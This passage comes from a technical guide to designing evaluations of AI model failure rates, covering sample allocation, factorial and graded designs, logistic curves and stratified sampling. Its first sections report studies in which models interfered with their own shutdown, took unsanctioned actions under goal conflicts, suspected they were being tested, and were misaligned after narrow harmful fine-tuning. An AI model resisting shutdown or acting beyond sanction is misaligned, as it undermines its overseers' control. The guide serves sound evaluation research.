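The study collected 628,653 samples but spread them unevenly. One pairing of a model with an environment got 122 samples and another got 9,844. The researchers did this to reduce their uncertainty as much as possible within the budget. For example, GPT-5 never failed in ten of the 11 environments, so they would have learned little about which factors mattered by running it more in those ten.

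The uneven split does not confound the factors, because their values were still random within each pairing, but it affects any average across models. Llama 3.3 70B had 60,281 samples and GPT-5 had 7,557, so an unweighted average over all samples would mostly describe models with many samples, like Llama.

When pooling models, Järviniemi and colleagues therefore reweighted the data so that each model counted equally. They also gave each environment a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of environments built from the same scenario. Unlike the traffic weights in the four-band example, these weights do not make the sample represent real use. The researchers call their reweighting "somewhat unprincipled". They would have preferred a regression that treated each environment as one draw from a wider population, but this would have required many more environments.

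About 6% of runs crashed, which could bias the results if some behaviours caused more crashes than others. Over 95% of the recorded errors came from external infrastructure, so this is probably a minor concern.

#### What the study found

The largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misalignment, and instructions about independence. Efficacy and the reasoning tag had small effects. Overall, the strategic factors explained slightly more than half of what the 12 factors could explain, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

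Some evidence suggested that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of it came from one environment. In that environment, a user tells the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as a failure. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed without a goal conflict, but with one they often asked the user for clarification before sending anything, which may be sensible. When the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

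An average can also hide opposite effects. More filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and barely changed it in Google's.

The regression contains only main effects, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the others. The researchers tested a few interactions involving efficacy, found none significant and did not look further. If a threat matters only when the model also has a goal, the study would report an average of its effects with and without a goal.

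#### Relative effects and ordinary use

Järviniemi and colleagues also apply their argument for studying changes in the failure rate to comparisons between models. If a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than the old one, it may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or a weaker tendency to interfere with any procedure humans set up. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by varying whether interfering would prevent the shutdown.

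This is a good reason to run such experiments, but it doesn't mean their results apply in other settings. The chip-buying environment shows that a relative effect can depend heavily on the scenario. The researchers also caution that their findings may not carry over to ordinary use because models sometimes noticed they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least some suspicion in 30% of the runs checked. Goal conflict raised the odds of suspicion in the Claude 4.5 models by up to about a factor of 2, so setting this variable also changed how much the scenario looked like a test. The data were too weak to show whether suspicion affected the failures.

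### Tuning a scenario until it fails

Random assignment doesn't protect against a mistake made while building the scenario. Suppose an evaluator writes a scenario in which the model is under threat, sees no failures, and keeps rewriting it until some appear. The evaluator then removes the threat, finds fewer failures, and concludes that the threat caused the failures. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. The failure rate would probably have dropped after almost any change, because the evaluator had picked the version in which it was unusually high.

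Chance alone can produce a large effect of this kind. If the true failure rate is 5% with or without the threat, and the evaluator tries 40 wordings 20 times each, there is a 96% chance that the model will fail three or more times on at least one wording, a measured rate of at least 15%. Without the threat, the rate will be back at about 5%, so the threat will appear to have tripled it.

Retesting the chosen wording on fresh runs would expose this error. It would not help if the wording does produce more failures but only when combined with the exact text of the threat. In that case, the evaluator has tuned only one of the two versions of the scenario.

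To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models, so that the tuning was not all done on one combination. This helped only partly because, for example, 75% of draws included a goal conflict, which gave more influence to revisions that worked well with a conflict. The researchers acknowledge this but do not think it seriously undermines the results.

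A factor that an evaluator never varied can also be the real cause. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, discusses a study in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. Later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Testing a version with clearer instructions could have revealed this, but removing the threat of shutdown would not have.

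Other researchers had found that training a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave more widely. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge still marked 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A study without such a control might attribute all its failures to the harmful data.

### Every combination, or several strengths

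With only a few factors, an evaluator can test every combination, which is called a full factorial design. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for manipulative prompts. They instructed the model to favour either truth or pleasing the user. The user's message could also contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: giving orders, insulting the model, making approval conditional on obedience, and insisting that it ignore contrary evidence. That makes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of each multiple-choice question.

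Because every combination occurs, An and colleagues could estimate interactions as well as main effects. They found that insisting on a false reality had the strongest effect, and that some kinds of pressure had opposite effects on different models or effects that depended on the model's instructions. However, running all 32 versions of their roughly 30,000 questions takes about 960,000 responses per model, and each additional on-off factor would double that number.

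The design also tests pressure only as on or off, so it gives just two points on a failure curve. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) instead used five levels of severity. The study started with 100 school maths problems and applied seven kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions. A language model wrote 5,673 edited problems, and 4,473 passed checks such as whether the answer was still the same.

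Golsefid labelled most edits by their measured severity rather than the severity she had requested, so a level 3 paraphrase that turned out to be mild counted as level 2. This avoids overstating the severity of mild edits, but it means that severity is again partly observed. Problems that are easy to paraphrase heavily may be over-represented at level 5, and they may also be easier or harder to solve than other problems. Comparing levels within the same base problem would control for this difference.

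The pooled results show how a graded scale can mislead. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, which looks like a collapse under severe edits. But its accuracy held up at every level for paraphrases, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences and padding. Golsefid attributes the drop mainly to questions with an impossible premise, which appeared only at level 5 and which o4-mini almost never rejected. Those questions are a different kind of test, not a stronger dose of the same one. (How many levels to use, and where to put them, is a separate choice.)

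### When the model determines the length

Sometimes the variable of interest is something that the model itself produces. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models make less consistent errors when they reason for longer. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

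Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it measures how inconsistent the errors are, regardless of how common they are.

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length and found that incoherence rose with length on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests. But they did not set the length and, as they point out, models reason for longer on harder questions. This comparison therefore has the same weakness as the table of long and short conversations.

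They then split each question's runs at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were still much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Question difficulty cannot explain this, because it is the same in both groups. But the model still determined the length of each run. An early mistake could both prolong the reasoning and make the answer erratic, in which case cutting the reasoning short would not help.

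The closest the study came to setting reasoning length was changing the reasoning budget, a control that developers offer for how much a model may think. Larger budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. This was mostly the opposite of the observed relationship, in which longer reasoning went with more incoherence. Hägele and colleagues report that incoherence varied more with natural differences in length than with the budget. That is an accurate description of the data, but it is not evidence that longer reasoning causes incoherence.

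A larger budget may change how the model checks its answers as well as how long it thinks, and the companies do not publish how their budgets work. Hägele and colleagues mention another study, by Ghosal and others, who prolonged the reasoning by inserting extra text and found that the answers varied more. As with padding a prompt, the effect of length seems to depend on how the researcher adds it.

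## Choosing which values to test, and how many times

An evaluator who can set the causal variable X still has to decide which values to test and how to divide the tests among them. The best choice depends on the shape of the failure curve, which the evaluator usually doesn't know yet.

### Measuring a straight line

The simplest case is a failure curve that is a straight line over a fixed range, with outcomes that scatter around the line with the same variance, σ², everywhere. Suppose the evaluator runs n independent tests and gets outcome yᵢ at value xᵢ. Write x̄ for the average of the tested values. The usual (least-squares) estimate of the slope is

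slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / S, where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Each outcome has variance σ², so the numerator has variance σ²S. Dividing by S divides the variance by S², which leaves

variance of the slope = σ² / S

The tested values should therefore be as far from their average as possible. If X is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, no x² can exceed 1, so S can't exceed n. S equals n only when half the tests are at each end, which gives a variance of σ²/n. If the tests are spread evenly over the range, their squared distances from the centre average 1/3, so the variance is 3σ²/n, and it would take 300 tests to match 100 at the ends.

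The penalty is smaller with only a few evenly spaced levels, at a factor of 1.5 for three levels and 2 for five. Doubling the width of the range cuts the variance of the estimated slope to a quarter, provided the line stays straight over the wider range.

The equal split assumes that every test costs the same. When costs differ, the sample sizes should be inversely proportional to the square roots of the costs per test (List, 2011). If a very long conversation costs 25 times as much as a short one, the evaluator should run five short ones for each long one.

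A post on a statistics blog, *An economist colleague writes in with a question* (2020), confirms that the edges of the range are best for estimating a slope, but adds that this "seems wrong, somehow". The unease is justified, because the result assumes a straight line. That assumption can be reasonable for calibrating instruments whose response is known to be roughly linear, and David and Arens (1959), in *Optimal Spacing in Regression Analysis*, recommend repeated measurements at two settings in that case, especially if changing the setting is inconvenient. Evaluators rarely know in advance that a model's failure rate changes roughly linearly with the input.

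### Detecting a bend

Testing only the lowest and highest values of the input variable gives two average failure rates, and a straight line fits any two points. The failure rate could rise sharply and then level off, stay flat and then climb, or peak in the middle, and the results would look the same.

Suppose the curve is a + bx + cx², where c measures the bend. At both −1 and 1, x² equals 1, so tests at those two values can estimate b and the sum a + c, but not a and c separately, no matter how many tests are run. *Optimal and Quasi-Optimal Designs* (Martins, Mendonça and Pestana, 2008) calls the best design for fitting a straight line "fatally inefficient" for detecting curvature.

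Adding a level in the middle solves this. The estimate of the bend is

c = ½ × (average at −1) − (average at 0) + ½ × (average at 1)

With n₁, n₂ and n₃ tests at the three levels, its variance is

σ² × (1/(4n₁) + 1/n₂ + 1/(4n₃))

The middle average has twice the multiplier of either end, so it should get twice as many tests, which makes the best split 1/4, 1/2, 1/4. *A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (Bartroff, 2011) gives a formula for the best share of tests at each level in any suitable set. When there are as many levels as coefficients, the formula makes each level's share proportional to the size of its multiplier, as it does here. The formula is useful when practical constraints fix the levels and the evaluator can choose only how many tests to run at each.

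The next table compares five designs on the range from −1 to 1. The variances are in units of σ²/n, so a design with twice the variance needs twice as many tests for the same precision.

| Design | Variance of the slope, b | Variance of the bend, c |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | cannot be estimated |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 at the ends and middle | 2 | 4 |
| One third at each of the same levels | 1.5 | 4.5 |
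| Five evenly spaced levels, equal shares | 2 | 5.7 |
| Spread evenly over the whole range | 3 | 11.25 |

Splitting the tests equally among the lowest, middle and highest values measures the bend almost as precisely as the best design for the bend, and it measures the slope more precisely. Martins and colleagues show that this split is also D-optimal, meaning it minimises the joint uncertainty about all three coefficients. Spreading the tests evenly over the whole range requires nearly three times as many tests as the best design to measure the bend equally well.

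But three levels can't detect more complicated curves, just as two can't detect a bend. A curve with an extra x³ term needs at least four levels, and each higher power of x adds one more. Martins and colleagues recommend two rounds of testing, the first to find out what kind of curve is needed and the second to measure it with a design that suits it.

### Pass-or-fail outcomes

The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is p(1 − p), which changes with the failure rate p. A straight line would also eventually predict failure rates below 0% or above 100%. Evaluators therefore often use a logistic curve, in which the logarithm of the odds is a straight line:

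log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

The curve is S-shaped. It crosses 50% at x = −a/b, and b determines how steeply it rises.

A single test provides p(1 − p) units of information about the log odds of failure, where p is the failure rate at the tested value. This is 0.25 where half the outputs fail, but only about 0.001 where one in a thousand fails. An evaluator therefore learns very little from testing values where almost all outputs pass or almost all fail. Testing only near the 50% point doesn't work either, because values so close together provide little information about how steeply the failure rate changes.

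The best compromise is to run half the tests at each of two values, equally far above and below the 50% point. If the log odds are −η at one value and η at the other, the joint precision for a and b is greatest when p(1 − p) × η is as large as possible. *D-Optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (Cui, 2022) gives the solution as η = 1.5434, which corresponds to failure rates of 17.6% and 82.4%.

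The best input values to test depend on the goal and on the exact shape of the curve. To measure steepness alone, the best values are farther out, where the failure rates are about 8% and 92%. For the probit curve, which is also S-shaped but based on the normal distribution, Cui's solution puts the tests where the failure rates are about 13% and 87%.

Many failure curves never get near 82%. If the highest failure rate within the permitted range is 20%, the same criterion puts half the tests at the value with that rate and half at the value where about 3% of outputs fail. Tests where the rate is 0.1% would be almost useless for locating the curve, even if such inputs are common in traffic.

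This advice is hard to follow because an evaluator has to know the curve already to find its 18% and 82% points. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, calculate how efficient a design is when the evaluator guesses the 50% point correctly but gets the steepness wrong. A design with an efficiency of 50% needs twice as many tests as the best design.

| True steepness | Efficiency if the guess was 0.5 | Efficiency if the guess was 1 | Efficiency if the guess was 2 |
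|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 42% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 100% |

If the evaluator's guess at the steepness is four times too shallow, efficiency falls to 5.72% and the evaluator needs about 17 times as many tests, because the chosen values are where 0.2% and 99.8% of outputs fail. A guess four times too steep requires only 2.4 times as many. An evaluator who is unsure of the steepness should therefore start with values closer together. A wrong guess about the 50% point would further increase the number of tests needed.

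### Pilots and sequential updating

The usual way around the difficulty is to learn about the curve in stages. Atkinson and Woods describe the procedure:

1. Start with a guess at the curve, or a range of plausible curves. A small pilot over widely spaced levels can supply one.
2. Work out the best levels for that guess and run a few tests there.
3. Fit the curve again using all the results so far.
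4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose x is the strength of a goal conflict, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a pilot of 100 tests gives fitted log odds of failure of −4 + 0.8x. The next batch should test x = 3.1 and x = 6.9, where the fitted log odds are −1.54 and 1.54. If the combined results change the fit to −5 + 1.25x, the batch after that should test x = 2.8 and x = 5.2.

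An evaluator who must fix the whole design in advance can choose one that does well on average over the plausible curves, or one that limits the loss under the worst of them. Atkinson and Woods warn that the worst case may be very unlikely, and that protecting against it can waste tests. Designs that work well under many possible curves typically test more than two values of the input.

If researchers access the model through a company's interface, the company may update it between batches. If later batches test different levels of X, the update can look like an effect of X. Repeating a few of the original tests in each batch would expose such an update, and running the tests within each batch in random order protects against changes partway through.

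### When the assumed shape is wrong

Suppose a model's failure rate is 2% in short conversations and jumps to 30% at some length between 60 and 80 turns, perhaps because its original instructions no longer fit in the text it can read at once. An evaluator who tests only conversations of 20 and 100 turns will see 2% and 30%. A straight line between those two points gives 16% at 60 turns and a logistic curve gives 9%, but the true rate there is 2%.

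With 1,000 tests at each length, the standard errors for the failure rates at 20 and 100 turns would be only 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points. This might make the evaluator too confident in the estimates for lengths in between, which would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

Testing more levels reduces this dependence. A jump between two neighbouring levels is confined to that gap, and a peak or plateau becomes visible if the levels are close enough together. However, some precision is lost. McClelland (1997), writing for psychologists, warned that testing many levels equally often is often inefficient for a researcher's specific question. This criticism is fair if the question is about a slope and the line is known to be straight. When the shape is in doubt, five levels seem a good choice. They measure the slope as precisely as the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 design, but need about 43% more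 tests to measure the bend equally precisely.

#### Where to put the levels

Supranes (2014), in *Design Strategies in Fitting a Nonlinear Model*, ran simulations that divided 30 observations between two parts of a curve. The largest prediction errors tended to shrink when the more sharply curved part got more of the observations. The evidence is fairly thin, since he used three invented curves and repeated each setting only 20 times, but the finding makes sense because a few points are enough to fit a nearly straight stretch. Supranes recommends even spacing when the curve's shape is unknown.

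Values can be evenly spaced on a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, seven lengths from 1 to 1,000 turns would be about 167 turns apart, with only one of them below 100 turns. On a logarithmic scale, each length is the same multiple of the one before, giving roughly 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316 and 1,000 turns. Logarithmic spacing is sensible if going from 10 to 20 turns is likely to matter about as much as going from 100 to 200.

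Choosing a scale also involves an assumption about the curve's shape, because a curve that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of length bends when plotted against length itself. If the evaluator has reason to expect a jump in the failure rate at a particular length, such as the limit on how much text the model can read, they should test lengths just below and just above it, however the other lengths are spaced.

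#### Testing the fit

Extra levels also allow a lack-of-fit test, which checks whether the results are farther from the fitted curve than chance would explain. This requires more distinct levels than the curve has coefficients. It also requires an estimate of "pure" error, the variation among tests with identical settings, which comes from repeating tests at the same level. Anderson (2012) includes the lack-of-fit test and both requirements in a checklist for good designs.

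For pass-or-fail outcomes, the variation expected by chance follows from the failure rate. If level i has nᵢ tests, an observed failure rate oᵢ and a fitted rate fᵢ, the test statistic is

misfit = Σ nᵢ(oᵢ − fᵢ)² / (fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))

Suppose the evaluator tests the model with the jump at five lengths, 200 times each, and fits a logistic curve:

| Length in turns | Observed failure rate | Fitted failure rate |
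|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 2% | 3.2% |
| 60 | 2% | 7.8% |
| 80 | 30% | 17.9% |
| 100 | 30% | 35.9% |

The misfit is 34. With five levels and two coefficients, a correct curve would produce a value above 7.8 only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator should reject the logistic shape. With 50 tests at each length and the same failure rates, the misfit would be 8.6, barely above 7.8. A small study can therefore easily pass this test with the wrong curve. Even with a lot of data, researchers can disagree about the shape of a real curve, such as how success falls with task length.

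### Adaptive designs under a wrong model

Choosing levels as the results come in can save many tests. In the example with the jump, the evaluator could test 60 turns, find a low failure rate, test 80, find a high one, and keep halving the gap. Four extra levels would narrow the jump's location to a 5-turn range. An evaluator who fixed the levels in advance would need 15, evenly spaced between 20 and 100, to get the same result. With 50 tests per level, the evaluator can expect one failure at a level below the jump and 15 at a level above it, and so would rarely misjudge which side of the jump a level is on.

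Halving the gap assumes that the failure rate jumps only once. If the rate also rose and fell again between 20 and 60 turns, the procedure would never test that range. An adaptive design collects data where they would be most informative if the assumed curve were correct, but data from those points may be unable to show that the curve is wrong.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues studied this problem in simulations in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). The true curve was quadratic, and in each of 1,000 simulated experiments an adaptive procedure chose 100 tests one at a time to be as informative as possible. When the fitted curve was quadratic or cubic, the adaptive procedure learned to predict outcomes over the whole range faster than random sampling did. When the fitted curve was a straight line, it ended up predicting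 worse than random sampling, and the damage grew with the size of the mismatch between the fitted and true curves.

For example, suppose the true curve is x² on the range from −1 to 1 and the evaluator fits a straight line. Tests at the two ends both give 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1, even though the true value in the middle is 0. Tests spread evenly over the range give a flat line at 1/3. Both lines are wrong, but the average squared error over the range is six times as large for the line fitted to the ends.

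Adaptation is only partly to blame. As Sloman and colleagues point out, the best next test for a linear regression with known noise doesn't depend on the outcomes so far, so the evaluator could have chosen the whole sequence in advance. A fixed design with the same levels would have the same weakness. The simulations are evidence against trusting any design, adaptive or fixed, that is optimal only for one assumed shape.

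They found the same pattern in a simulation where this excuse doesn't apply. The simulated subjects chose between accepting a gamble and getting nothing. The adaptive procedure assumed the wrong theory of how people weigh risks, and it led to worse predictions than choosing gambles at random.

As one remedy, Sloman and colleagues tried assuming that outcomes are noisier than they are. In the linear simulations, multiplying the assumed standard deviation by ten removed the disadvantage compared with random sampling. However, nearly all the improvement came from vaguer predictions rather than a better choice of tests. The remedy may therefore help an evaluator avoid overconfident estimates, but it does little to help locate where the curve bends.

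Sloman and colleagues also suggest including more exploratory tests and checking the assumed model. These suggestions seem more useful for failure curves. For example, an evaluator could reserve a fifth of the budget for levels spread over the whole range, choose those levels before seeing any results, and use the results from them in a lack-of-fit test.

### More prompts or more runs of each prompt

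Since a model can answer the same input differently each time, the evaluator must also decide whether to spend the tests at each level on new prompts or on repeated runs of the same ones. Suppose there are n prompts at one value of X, drawn at random from the prompts of interest, with m runs of each. The variance of the measured failure rate is

B/n + W/(nm)

B is the between-prompt variance, which measures how much the failure probability p differs from prompt to prompt. W is the within-prompt variance, which is the average of p(1 − p) over prompts and comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Running each prompt more times reduces only the part containing W, while adding more prompts reduces both parts.

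Suppose that a quarter of prompts fail 65% of the time and the rest fail 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 20%, with B = 0.0675 and W = 0.0925. An evaluator with 1,000 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 points |

Even an infinite number of runs on 100 prompts would leave a standard error of 2.6 points, twice that of 1,000 prompts with one run each. If the total number of runs is fixed and adding prompts takes no extra resources, the evaluator should use as many prompts as possible.

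Prompts aren't always free. A realistic scenario may take a person hours to write, while another run costs a few pence. If a new prompt costs k times as much as a run, the best number of runs per prompt is

m = √(k × W / B)

With k = 100, this gives about 12 runs per prompt in the example. The same budget would buy either 100 prompts with 12 runs each or about 111 prompts with one run each. The standard error is 2.7 points with 12 runs per prompt and 3.8 points with one.

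Paired designs use the same formula with different variances. If the evaluator runs every base prompt at both a short and a long length, B becomes the variance between prompts in the effect of length, and W becomes the sum of the within-prompt variances at the two lengths. Length may affect prompts similarly even when their failure rates differ greatly. In that case B is small, and repeating runs loses much less precision than in the table.

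A common mistake is to count repeated runs of the same prompt as independent tests. With 100 prompts and 10 runs each, this gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 2.8. It also invalidates the lack-of-fit test, which assumes independent outcomes. In the example with the jump, suppose the 200 tests at each length were 20 prompts with 10 runs each, with different prompts at each length. If the variance were inflated by a factor of 4.8, as it is with the 100 prompts, correcting for this would reduce the misfit from 34 to about 7. That is below the 7.8 needed to reject the logistic curve, so the apparent jump could be due to differences between the prompts used at each length.

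## Stratified sampling: dividing the budget among ranges of the variable

When test inputs come from traffic, the evaluator can divide the recorded values of X into ranges and decide how many inputs to test from each. The equal sample in the four-band example used 2,500 tests per band. It measured prevalence less precisely than a random sample, but other ways of dividing the 10,000 tests are more precise.

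In stratified sampling, the evaluator draws a chosen number of inputs at random from each stratum. Suppose stratum 1 has a share s₁ of traffic and a fraction r̂₁ of the n₁ tests in it fail, and so on for k strata. The estimate is then

estimated prevalence = s₁r̂₁ + s₂r̂₂ + … + sₖr̂ₖ

This gives the same result as weighting each conversation separately. The estimate is unbiased for any division of the budget that gives every stratum at least one test, provided the evaluator fixes the division in advance and knows the traffic shares. The shares are easy to get for conversation length, because a developer can count the turns in every conversation without grading any of them.

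The draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add:

variance = s₁²r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + … + sₖ²rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

Because the shares are squared, an imprecise failure rate does little harm to the total if the stratum has little traffic. (For a fixed test set, the evaluator also multiplies each term by the fraction of that stratum left untested.)

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

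There are three standard ways to divide n tests:

- Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of traffic, so stratum 1 gets n × s₁ tests.
- Equal allocation gives each of the k strata n/k tests.
- Neyman allocation makes each stratum's number of tests proportional to s × σ, where σ = √(r(1 − r)) is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail outcome in that stratum.

Neyman allocation gives the lowest possible variance for the prevalence estimate. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that adding a test to a stratum that already has m tests lowers the variance by an amount proportional to s²σ² / (m(m + 1)). Under proportional allocation in the four-band example, an extra test in the longest band lowers the variance about 146 times as much as one in the shortest. Moving tests to the longest band therefore keeps reducing the variance until an extra test would lower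 it by the same amount in every band, which happens when m is roughly proportional to s × σ, as in Neyman allocation.

The rule goes back to *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934), which compared stratified sampling with deliberately selecting a sample that looks representative. A later review, *Sample survey theory and methods*, credits Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

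The next table shows these allocations for the four-band example, along with two others better suited to estimating the failure curve. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Allocation | Tests: shortest | Tests: second | Tests: third | Tests: longest | Standard error of prevalence | Standard error in longest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.039 | 13 |
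| Equal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.058 | 0.8 |
| Neyman | 8,121 | 1,405 | 360 | 114 | 0.035 | 3.7 |
| Equal absolute precision | 54 | 163 | 1,068 | 8,715 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Equal precision in log odds | 7,188 | 2,401 | 366 | 45 | 0.036 | 6.0 |

Proportional allocation gives a variance only 3% lower than a simple random sample does. It removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between bands, but here almost all the variance is within bands. For example, one in a thousand of the shortest conversations fails, and knowing that a conversation is in this band doesn't help predict whether it will fail.

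Proportional allocation can still help keep a small test set balanced. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose 200 problems from each of three benchmarks so that the mix of difficulties matched the full set.

Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 21% compared with a random sample, so 10,000 tests give the precision of about 12,600 random ones. It also puts 114 tests in the longest band instead of 10. If the cost per test differs between strata, the square-root rule applies here too, so the evaluator should divide each stratum's s × σ by the square root of its cost per test.

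### Allocations for the failure curve

If nothing confounds length, the failure rates in the four bands are four points on the failure curve. The traffic shares then no longer matter, because each point is equally interesting regardless of how many users send inputs of that length. But the evaluator has to decide what it means to measure all the points equally well.

One option is to give every band the same standard error in percentage points. The variance of a measured rate is r(1 − r)/n, so the number of tests must be proportional to r(1 − r). In the example, 87% of the tests go to the longest band, and every band has a standard error of 0.43 points. That is precise enough for a rate of 20%, but it is more than four times as large as a rate of 0.1%. The shortest band gets 54 tests, in which the evaluator will probably see no failures.

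The other answer is to give every band the same standard error in log odds. A test in a band with failure rate r provides r(1 − r) units of information on that scale, so the number of tests in the band must be proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)). The shortest band gets 72% of the tests, because its failures are rare and measuring a low rate takes many trials. The expected number of failures in each band is between seven and nine, and the estimated odds are typically off by a factor of about 1.45.

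The choice of scale can reverse the best design. Suppose the evaluator only wants to compare the shortest band with the longest. Putting 93% of the tests in the longest band gives the most precise estimate of the difference in percentage points, while putting 93% in the shortest gives the most precise estimate of the odds ratio. An evaluator who wants to forecast extra failures needs the difference in percentage points.

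In this example, allocating tests for equal precision in log odds happens to be nearly as good for estimating prevalence as Neyman allocation, because traffic falls from band to band at about the rate that makes the two rules agree. If the four bands had equal traffic, Neyman allocation would put 64% of the tests in the longest band, whereas equal precision in log odds would still put 72% in the shortest. In general, an evaluator who wants to estimate both prevalence and the curve needs a compromise allocation, worked out in a later section.

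### Strata built on predicted failure

An evaluator who only wants to estimate prevalence can stratify on any feature they can record for all the traffic, and does not need to use the causal variable. Features that predict failure work best.

Suppose a lightweight automatic classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky, and these contain 80% of all failures. With the same overall prevalence of 0.155%, the failure rate is 12.4% among flagged conversations and 0.03% among the rest. Neyman allocation puts about 1,580 of the 10,000 tests in the flagged stratum, and the standard error falls to 0.021 percentage points. A random sample would need about 36,000 tests to match that. Two strata based on risk therefore estimate prevalence much more precisely than four based on length.

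Most of this benefit comes from making flagged conversations a larger share of the tests than they are of traffic. With proportional allocation, the same two strata would reduce the variance by only 10%, because when failures are rare, most conversations pass even in the risky stratum.

However, strata based on predicted failure reveal little about how the failure rate changes with conversation length. They mostly confirm that conversations predicted to be risky fail more often, and very long conversations may still be scarce in both strata. An evaluator who wants the benefits of stratifying by both length and predicted risk can divide each length band by predicted risk.

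### Tests on image classifiers

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) compared random, proportional and Neyman designs for estimating the accuracy of CLIP, which matches images with written labels. They divided the images into ten strata based on either visual features or a model's confidence in the label. The confidence came from CLIP itself or from a larger, usually more accurate version.

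Stratifying on confidence generally worked better than stratifying on visual features, and the larger model's confidence worked better still. Compared with random sampling, stratified designs needed about a tenth as many labelled images on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as many on Stanford Cars. On Dmlab Frames they needed as many as random sampling, because CLIP was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

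Proportional allocation was never worse than random sampling, but Neyman allocation sometimes was, because it relies on standard deviations that were estimated from the model's confidence and could be wrong. On one dataset, it assigned too few tests to images about which CLIP was almost certain, even though CLIP's accuracy on them varied considerably.

Neyman allocation became reliable once Fogliato and colleagues used the larger model and calibrated its confidence to match how often CLIP was right. However, the calibration used labels for half of each dataset, far more than an evaluator on a small budget would have. They recommend proportional allocation as the default, which is sensible for measuring ordinary accuracy. For rare failures, it gives up most of the possible saving, as the example with flagged conversations shows.

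### Tests on language models

Savings on language models have so far been more modest in one study and mixed in another.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model answered each benchmark question ten times. The researchers sorted the questions into five strata by how much these answers disagreed, then used a version of Neyman allocation to choose which of the larger model's answers to grade. Across four benchmarks, they needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling for the same precision.

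On one of these benchmarks, they compared the mean squared error of several allocations, which equals the variance when an estimate is unbiased. Proportional and equal allocation each had about 91% of the error of random sampling, their own method had 84%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations had 83%. Differences of a few points may be noise, since at 100 tests their method apparently had a lower error than the theoretical optimum.

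Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, studied 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each of a system's 1,000 answers, so the researchers could check how well 250 of those judgements estimated the result from all 1,000. They divided the answers into ten strata by an automatic score. For most systems, random sampling had roughly two to three times the mean squared error of proportional allocation across these strata. The automatic score probably helped more than disagreement between a smaller model's answers because it rated the same answers that people judged.

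They also compared strata based on predicted outcomes with strata based on a recorded feature. In one dataset of human preferences with four task categories, splitting each category into ten strata by automatic score reduced the error by 30% or 38%, depending on which model did the scoring.

Unequal allocation was much less dependable. Liu, Zou and colleagues estimated the standard deviations from the scores and used them in a Neyman-style rule. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, the five lowest-scoring strata contained no variation, so the rule could safely move tests elsewhere. In the worst case, the automatic scorer gave answers in the top stratum a near-certain probability of being good, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 tests to five, even though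 23% of those answers were bad.

Unequal allocation gave more precise estimates for most systems but did not lead to better comparisons between them. With 100 judgements per system, it picked the wrong system as the best 14.2% of the time, against 10.1% for proportional allocation.

### A pilot without failures

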